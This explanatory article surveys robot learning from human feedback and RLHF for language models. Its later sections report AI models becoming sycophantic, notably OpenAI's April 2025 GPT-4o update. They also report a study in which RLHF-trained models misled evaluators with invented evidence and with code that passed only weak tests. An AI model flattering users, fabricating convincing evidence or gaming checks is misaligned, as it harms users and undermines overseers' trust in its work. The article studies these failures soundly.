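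HuGE protects the policy from people's mistakes by keeping their feedback separate from policy training, but this also prevents them from using feedback to correct the designer's mistakes. HuGE is a poor fit for tasks where people have to convey the aim itself, such as how gently a robot should handle a glass. A goal state describes only where everything should end up, so a path that slams the microwave shut on the way to the cabinet counts as a success. A learned reward can reflect preferences about how the robot carries out the task.

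### What the noise test covers

HuGE still solved the four rooms environment when Torne and colleagues added random noise to the synthetic labeller's distances. In one example they added Gaussian noise of 1, which is large because the start is only about 1.6 from the goal.

The noise is less harmful than it sounds because most of the errors it causes are on close calls. If it has a standard deviation of 1 and falls independently on each distance, the difference between two noisy distances has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The labeller then gets the order wrong 36% of the time for states that are really 0.5 apart, roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms. The error rate is 13% for states 1.6 apart and 47% for states 0.1 apart. The labeller is still right more often than wrong on every pair, so enough answers will reveal the true order.

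A crowd that always preferred the wrong room would be a much harder test, which Torne and colleagues did not try. Li and colleagues have since shown with other methods that the effect of errors depends on which cases are judged wrongly. The four rooms are also small enough to explore without much guidance. An agent that sought out unfamiliar states without any feedback got close to the goal, so HuGE could probably have succeeded there with useless answers. Testing the same noise in the kitchen would have been more informative.

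In the example with a noise level of 1, the goal selector's scores had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. Torne and colleagues argue that an agent maximising these scores would get stuck on a wrong peak, whereas HuGE visits all three and learns a route to each. This explains the difference well, but they illustrate it with a map of the scores and do not train an agent to maximise them.

### Guidance that cancels out

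An older technique keeps guidance in the reward without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and it is now known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds a bonus to the task's own reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

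Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term is 0 if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, and in an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks it to 0. The total is then always −Φ₀. The agent's behaviour can't change its starting state, so every policy gets the same total bonus and the ranking of policies stays the same.

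The false peak at the hinge shows how this works with a bad potential. Suppose the hinge has a potential of 2, every other state has a potential of 0, γ is 0.9, and the agent earns a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal in three moves. Staying at the hinge adds a shaping reward of −0.2 per step (0.9 × 2 − 2), which sums to −2 after discounting. Leaving adds −2 at once and nothing afterwards, but it also earns the task reward, worth 0.81 after discounting. Leaving is therefore better, with a total of −1.19 against −2 for staying. When the agent maximised people's scores directly, a hinge score above 3 made staying the better choice at any discount factor, but no hinge score can do that when it is used as a potential.

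People's comparisons could supply the potential. Unlike the theory behind GCSL, this guarantee also holds in environments with randomness. But it covers only which policy is best, and the agent still has to find that policy. An agent that has never reached the goal loses 2 by leaving the hinge and only 0.2 by staying another step, so a bad potential can delay learning for a long time, much as bad feedback does in HuGE. Some of the terms also no longer cancel if the system updates the potentials from new answers in the middle of an episode.

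Torne and colleagues did not train an agent on the sparse reward plus shaping. Their PPO agent with a dense reward received the hand-written score at every step, not the change in that score. Adding shaping to the sparse reward would have been a fairer test of whether guidance has to stay out of the reward to be safe.

### Wrong turns on a physical robot

In simulation, misdirected exploration wastes only computing time. On a physical robot, each wrong intermediate goal sends the arm to the wrong place, where HuGE then has it move at random. If people favour the hinge side of the cabinet, the gripper may hit the hinge thousands of times before the robot learns to open the door. HuGE's convergence claim covers only the policy at the end of training, not how much damage the robot does during training.

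Some mistakes also prevent the agent from trying again. The argument for eventual success holds only if the robot can always return to a useful state, which it can't do after breaking the handle or pushing a bowl off the table. Resets solve this only if they can restore everything the robot might disturb. GEAR's reachability check doesn't prevent these mistakes, because a state can be easy to reach and still be dangerous.

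A designer can limit the arm's force and speed, or remove dangerous states from the list of possible breadcrumbs. The agent can't select a removed state, so it may never find the goal if the only route there passes through removed states.

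## How do methods that tell the agent exactly what to do fare with non-expert teachers?

A teacher who steers the arm through the task, or takes over when it heads for the hinge, can spare the robot most of the random searching that HuGE requires. But the robot then learns from the teacher's movements, so their quality matters much more.

### Why small copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning never copies the demonstrations perfectly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that one mistake may lead the agent into situations that never came up in the expert's demonstrations, so its errors compound.

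Suppose the policy makes a wrong move on 1% of steps and can't return to the demonstrated path. Over 100 steps, it stays on the path to the end only 37% of the time and spends an average of 37 steps off it. If it could always recover at the next step, it would lose only one step on average. Over 200 steps, the average time off the path roughly triples, to about 114 steps.

The same paper introduced DAgger, which adds examples of recovery to the training data:

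1. The policy learns from the expert's demonstrations.
2. The policy acts, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those situations.
4. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where a human expert supplied the actions, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied them. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) says DAgger's main advantage is that it learns to recover from past mistakes.

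However, the expert has to stay available during training and know the right action in situations created by the agent's mistakes. In a racing game, the expert only has to choose how to turn the wheel, but few people could name the right movement for a seven-jointed arm. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person takes control when the robot performs poorly, and the policy learns to copy what the person does.

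### Demonstrations from a crowd

*RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) is a platform that lets people steer a simulated robot arm by moving an iPhone while they watch the arm in a web browser. Eight university students used it to sort objects into bins, taking an average of 90 seconds with the phone, 79 with a virtual reality controller, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the virtual reality controller was not statistically significant, though a study of eight people could easily miss a real difference.

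Remote contractors then used the platform to record more than 2,200 successful demonstrations in 137.5 hours of operation. That is nearly four minutes per success, over twice as long as the students needed with a phone on the sorting task. The contractors may have been slower, or the total may include failed attempts. Agents trained with these demonstrations learned multi-step tasks from a sparse reward, and more demonstrations led to better and more consistent results. But the agents also used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that copying the demonstrations would have been enough.

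*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later used the platform to measure how much the operator's skill matters. Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced operators, two were adequate and two were inexperienced. In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can to another bin, and in the harder Square task, it fits a square nut onto a rod. The table shows the success rates of policies that copied these demonstrations, with and without a memory of earlier steps.

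| Operators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

On Square, adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced ones lowered the success rate of the policy without memory from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Whether weak demonstrations help depends on the learner. Memory may help because people's actions also depend on what happened earlier. For example, an operator who has just missed a grasp may back off before trying again.

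Two methods that learn from rewards did much worse on the same recordings, even though such methods might be expected to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. With the experienced operators' data for Square, one method succeeded 32% of the time and the other less than 1%.

Each skill level had only two operators, so some of the differences may come from individual habits. The reported success rates are each policy's best result during training, so they are all somewhat higher than a user could expect.

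### Doing better than the demonstrations

A policy that copies a clumsy operator will usually be clumsy too. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues tested on Atari games, avoids this by learning a reward from demonstrations that people have ranked from worst to best, then training an agent to maximise that reward.

Suppose three poor demonstrations open a cabinet door by 5, 10 and 20 degrees. A reward function fitted to their ranking may give higher scores to wider openings, including a 90-degree opening that nobody demonstrated. In seven of the eight Atari games, the T-REX agent outscored the best demonstration it had learned from, often by more than a factor of two.

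D-REX, a follow-up method, also removes the need for people to rank anything. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random actions and assumes that the noisier attempts are worse. This works only if the demonstrator was better than random.

Both methods use the fitted score as the agent's reward, so they share the weaknesses of other learned rewards. T-REX also depends on accurate rankings, as its failure on Enduro showed.

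### Votes on single actions

People who can't steer an arm may still recognise a good move. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had a teacher label the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". Their method doesn't turn these labels into rewards. Instead, it uses them to estimate the probability that an action is good:

P(action is good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

C is the probability that a label is correct, and d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for that action in that situation. If d is 2, the probability that the action is right is 0.94 for a teacher who is right 80% of the time, but only 0.60 for one who is right 55% of the time. The less reliable teacher would need a lead of about 14 "right" labels to reach 0.94. On average, that would take roughly 140 labels, because nearly half would be wrong and each wrong label would cancel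 a correct one.

The agent also learns from the task's own reward. When it chooses an action, it multiplies the probability based on its own experience by the one based on the labels. Suppose its experience favours pushing the door over pulling it, by 0.7 to 0.3, and pulling has a lead of two "right" labels. With the 80% teacher, the agent pulls 87% of the time. With the 55% teacher, it pulls only 39% of the time, so it still usually follows its own experience.

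Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with adding the labels to the game's reward and with adding them to the agent's estimate of each action's value. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did as well over 300 games as one with no teacher, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Use of the labels | Pac-Man, 55% correct | Frogger, 55% correct | Pac-Man, 80% correct | Frogger, 80% correct |
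|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Shaping | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Added to the reward | −0.47 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Added to the action values | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The teacher labelled every action at 55% accuracy and about half of them at 80%. Policy Shaping made almost no use of the nearly random labels, so they did almost no harm. But it had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the teacher's true accuracy, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels.

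When the researchers set the agent to treat an 80% reliable teacher as only 55% reliable, most of the benefit disappeared. Overestimating the teacher's reliability sped up learning in these two games, but the researchers warn that it can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so mistakes that teachers share can badly mislead the agent. Suppose ten people all call the correct pull "wrong", and the agent assumes that each is 80% reliable. The agent's estimate of the probability that the pull is good falls to about one in a million. Its own experience could correct this only if it tried the pull, which it is now very unlikely to do.

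Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers from a university campus, who played Pac-Man for five minutes and then labelled the moves in videos of the game. For comparison, a program labelled the same moves according to a policy that always won. The researchers set C to 0.7 and acknowledged that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

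| Teacher | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers' labels were more useful than the program's because the program had only one way to win and marked good alternatives as wrong. All the agents eventually learned to win, so the scores mainly reflect how quickly they learned. Most people also know Pac-Man well enough to recognise a bad move.

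The instructions affected the labels too. Volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. When the researchers told them that the agent would take silence as approval, average scores fell to 447 and 371. Scores changed little (459 and 410) when the researchers told them that silence meant the agent could have done better.

### Taking over during training

*The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that a teacher who labels actions afterwards can criticize a bad move but can't prevent it. On a physical robot, a person can prevent some bad moves by taking control.

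*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which combines human takeovers with a sparse reward. The operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure, which are used to train a program to recognise when the task is complete. The operator then usually records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches the robot and, when it gets stuck or seems about to go wrong, takes over with a 3D mouse.

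The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store. The other half comes from the robot's own experience, which also includes the corrections. The policy learns to maximise the reward for finishing the task, so the robot can abandon a clumsy correction if it finds something better, whereas HG-DAgger would copy the correction.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, which included inserting a memory card, assembling furniture and fitting a belt around pulleys. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took six. Policies trained only to imitate people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. On ten of the tasks, these policies were trained using HG-DAgger, with as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of correction, and they averaged about 54%.

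Tests on two of the tasks show how much the corrections contributed:

| Training method | Memory card | Car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human help | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Copying 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Copying demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% |

Some tasks did not need corrections. Reinforcement learning with demonstrations alone reached a 100% success rate at flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement that would be hard to correct midway.

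Luo and colleagues did not test HIL-SERL with unskilled operators, but their advice suggests that operators need some instruction. They advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success. Early in the agent's training, these make it overestimate how promising a situation is. A beginner trying to help could easily make this mistake. Mistakes in the examples of success and failure could do more lasting damage, since those examples define the reward.

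### Corrections for larger robot models

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a much larger model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a two-armed robot. It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, it then learns from further demonstrations, its own attempts and, for some tasks, takeovers by expert operators.

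People label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the system uses its predictions to mark each action as good or bad. The policy trains on all the actions and their marks, and when it runs, the system prompts it for good actions.

The final model succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso and assembling boxes, but less often at folding a wider variety of laundry. On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

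For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. If every attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed in testing, those 360 attempts would have taken 60 hours per round. Takeovers may not have been essential for every task, since the model also improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without them. It reached 97% in a stricter shirt-folding test, also without takeovers.

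The system marks every human correction as good, even if the second network would rate it differently. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always correct the robot well, although they say that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. The assumption would be much weaker with untrained operators.

Researchers have since tried to make better use of the operator's time. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes a system that uses the policy's uncertainty to decide when it needs human help. It also describes RaC, which learns from human corrections how to recover during long tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five physical tasks, but each method still starts with 20 successful demonstrations and needs a person with a 3D mouse.

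### What each kind of teaching costs

Answering all the comparisons in one of HuGE's robot tests would take less than ten minutes at the kitchen volunteers' pace, but the robot needed at least six hours of practice. HIL-SERL needed far less robot time on most tasks, but someone had to supervise it. The two methods were tested on different tasks, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trade-off.

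| Method | Skill needed | Human time | Robot time | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Steering the robot through the whole task | Up to hundreds of demonstrations | Mainly the time to record them | The policy may copy it |
| Labelling actions (Policy Shaping) | Recognising a good move | Often several labels per situation | A full course of reinforcement learning | The agent may avoid a good action |
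| Takeovers in HIL-SERL | Steering, and knowing when to step in | Supervision for 1 to 6 hours | 1 to 6 hours | Learning may slow, but the task reward can correct it |
| Takeovers in π∗0.6 | Expert steering | 360 supervised attempts per round for boxes | 960 attempts per round for boxes | The policy learns it as a good action |
| Comparisons in HuGE | Recognising progress | Under 10 minutes, plus five demonstrations | 6 to about 30 hours | The robot explores in the wrong place |

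Direct instruction works best when a skilled operator is available and the robot would almost never succeed by chance. When inserting a memory card, for example, the robot tilts the card if it pushes slightly too hard and can't get it in if it pushes too gently. The robot can learn little about how hard to push from a comparison of two pictures, but an operator can guide it through the movement. An operator may also be able to stop the robot before it breaks something, which is an advantage with fragile equipment.

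This advantage shrinks when people understand the task but can't control the robot well enough, as in Vanc and colleagues' cable test. Copying a handful of demonstrations also did worse than HuGE on all six of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks. With non-expert teachers, it may be better to have a skilled person record a few demonstrations and then let the crowd compare pictures. GEAR's physical robots learned in roughly this way.

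## What happens when users' feedback trains a language model?

Chatbot developers also start with demonstrations from skilled people and then ask a larger group for comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe three standard stages:

1. The language model learns to imitate answers that people have written.
2. People known as raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula.
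3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The second and third stages follow the loop that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots.

A sensor could confirm that the kitchen cabinet was open, but not that a chatbot gave someone good advice about leaving a job. For chatbots, the raters' answers therefore usually have to define success as well as guide the model towards it.

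### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The third stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first stage. Li and Yan give the best possible policy under this penalty:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(r / β)

Here r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers typically choose a small β. The best value for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, was around 0.01 to 0.02.

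Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and raters choose the flattering one 52.5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward difference of 0.1. If β were 1, the trained model would also flatter 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.02, flattery becomes exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148, times as likely as frankness, so the model flatters 99.3% of the time. Real training often stops short of this optimum, and the exact figure depends on how developers scale the reward, but training can still turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

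Random errors can have the same effect when labels are scarce. Suppose a different group of raters has no preference between the two answers. One answer will still win slightly more often by chance, and so get a higher learned reward. The table shows how much more likely the model is to give that answer because of a typical chance difference, alongside the effect of the shared taste for flattery.

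| Comparisons of the two answers | Effect of chance | Effect of the shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,000 times as likely | 148 times as likely |
| 10,000 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 times | 148 times |

A real reward model learns from many different pairs at once, so it doesn't need 10,000 comparisons of any one pair. However, more labels reduce only the effect of chance. They give a more precise estimate of the taste that users share, and training then exploits that taste.

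*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its users. Training initially makes the model agree more if, among the answers it gives before RLHF, those that endorse the user's view have a higher average learned reward than the others. The proposed remedy changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing it from agreeing more often than it did before RLHF.

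*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, and points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal a bias they all share, just as a majority vote couldn't correct the crowd that favoured the hinge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

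The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

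OpenAI attributes only part of the problem to this signal. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused sycophancy in combination. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct way to measure that signal's effect.

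The accounts also differ on whether using thumbs data was new. The first presents it as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the second says the update introduced it as an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way, but the company does not explain the difference.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in normal use, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This made the test a poor safeguard, because a model trained to earn approval should do well when judged by the same kind of approval.

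Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Raters usually work from instructions and compare two answers side by side, whereas a user who clicks the thumbs-up button is rating a single answer. That answer is often about the user's own life, and the user may sincerely like it even if it serves them badly later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI had plenty of feedback, but collecting more would not have corrected this problem.

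### When evaluators cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. They used tasks with known solutions so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the question-answering task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was specific to the task and had been trained on people's judgements of such arguments, while the other was general and had been trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare two chatbots' answers. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

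In the programming task, the model wrote code, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. A program was correct only if it passed all of the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

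The evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. Correctness barely improved, but approval rose in all three experiments.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
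| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since they were paid more for correct judgements, used the full three minutes in the question-answering task, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540). The model's arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

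These evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, so the problem is not limited to non-experts. Anyone who doesn't have time to check an answer has to judge it partly by how convincing it looks.

### A dispute over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They inspected the code for the question-answering task and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They estimate that in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer. The reward model's input did not include the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

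A rerun of the general reward model experiment used full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. With the full stories, the model learned to answer correctly instead of just sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing information, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The newer model or another of their changes must therefore have contributed. They also did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments.

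According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that never sees the story, but a weaker one of hiding most of the story from the language model, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. Training cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass all of the tests, presumably with the same limits, and it misled evaluators far less, so the weak reward seems to have caused at least part of the effect. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and agree that optimising for users' feedback has caused such problems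 in real products, but they doubt that these experiments show how often they occur when developers use paid raters.

### Which answers do raters see?

A language model also has to explore, because raters can only teach it about answers it has produced. In offline training, developers collect all the comparisons beforehand, while in online training the model keeps producing new answers for raters to compare. The choice of which new answers to compare therefore determines what the model can learn.

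Li and Yan show how a plausible rule for choosing pairs can fail. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1 and the only other answers, B and C, each have a reward of 0. The rule favours answers that might turn out to be much better than a fixed baseline, which here is mostly A. If raters have not yet seen A, the rule can score A as worthless and B or C as excellent. It then keeps selecting B and C for comparison, which can never reveal that both are worse than A.

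The first pair leaves out A with probability 4/9. After that, the model's chance of producing A can be as low as about exp(−R/β), where R is the highest reward the method allows. If R/β is 10, there is at least a 16% chance the model will still be far from the best policy after 11,000 comparisons. The gripper at the hinge had a similar problem, because new clips mostly showed more hovering.

Comparing every new answer with one from the original model can fail too. If the original model nearly always gives bad answers, the new answer wins almost every time, and the ratings don't show which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current version of the model with one from the version just before it. The comparison point improves along with the model, and each comparison gives information about a difference in reward that is still uncertain and matters for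 the next update.

They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). With β at 0.02, this is close to the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Their method also avoids the exponential delays of the earlier rules. The proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and the paper includes no experiments.

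Other methods are designed to require fewer labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) collects a label only when the preference between two answers is uncertain. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose informative comparisons in batches so that many people can answer at once.

Li and Yan assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single true reward, so every error is random. If raters share a preference for flattery, the error is systematic, and better questions will only help the reward model learn that preference sooner.

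### Using a separate check

Some tasks have an independent check, such as tests for a program or a known answer to a reading question. Wen and colleagues used these checks as the reward in an additional experiment and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than it had under the original rewards.

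That experiment removed human judgement from the reward but did not use it to guide the search. In principle, a developer could do both, as in HuGE. Raters could pick the most promising of several unfinished programs for the model to continue from, and the model would then learn to imitate only finished programs that passed every test. A wrong choice would waste attempts, but it could not make a broken program count as a success. However, hindsight relabelling has no easy equivalent here. A failed program may solve some other problem, but somebody would have to identify that problem before the model could learn from it.

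A check can also be too weak. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple automatic tests, and it learned to pass them without solving the problem. Evaluators' judgements correlated more strongly with those two tests (0.59) than with the full set of tests (0.49). An automatic check protects against human error only if it covers the cases that people overlook, much as HuGE needs the designer to enter the right goal.

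Even a complete set of tests leaves out qualities such as readability. In the reading task, one model was trained on correct answers, with no reward for good explanations. It chose better answers, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

For open-ended conversation, a developer can at least leave some checks out of the reward and use them to decide whether to release a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.
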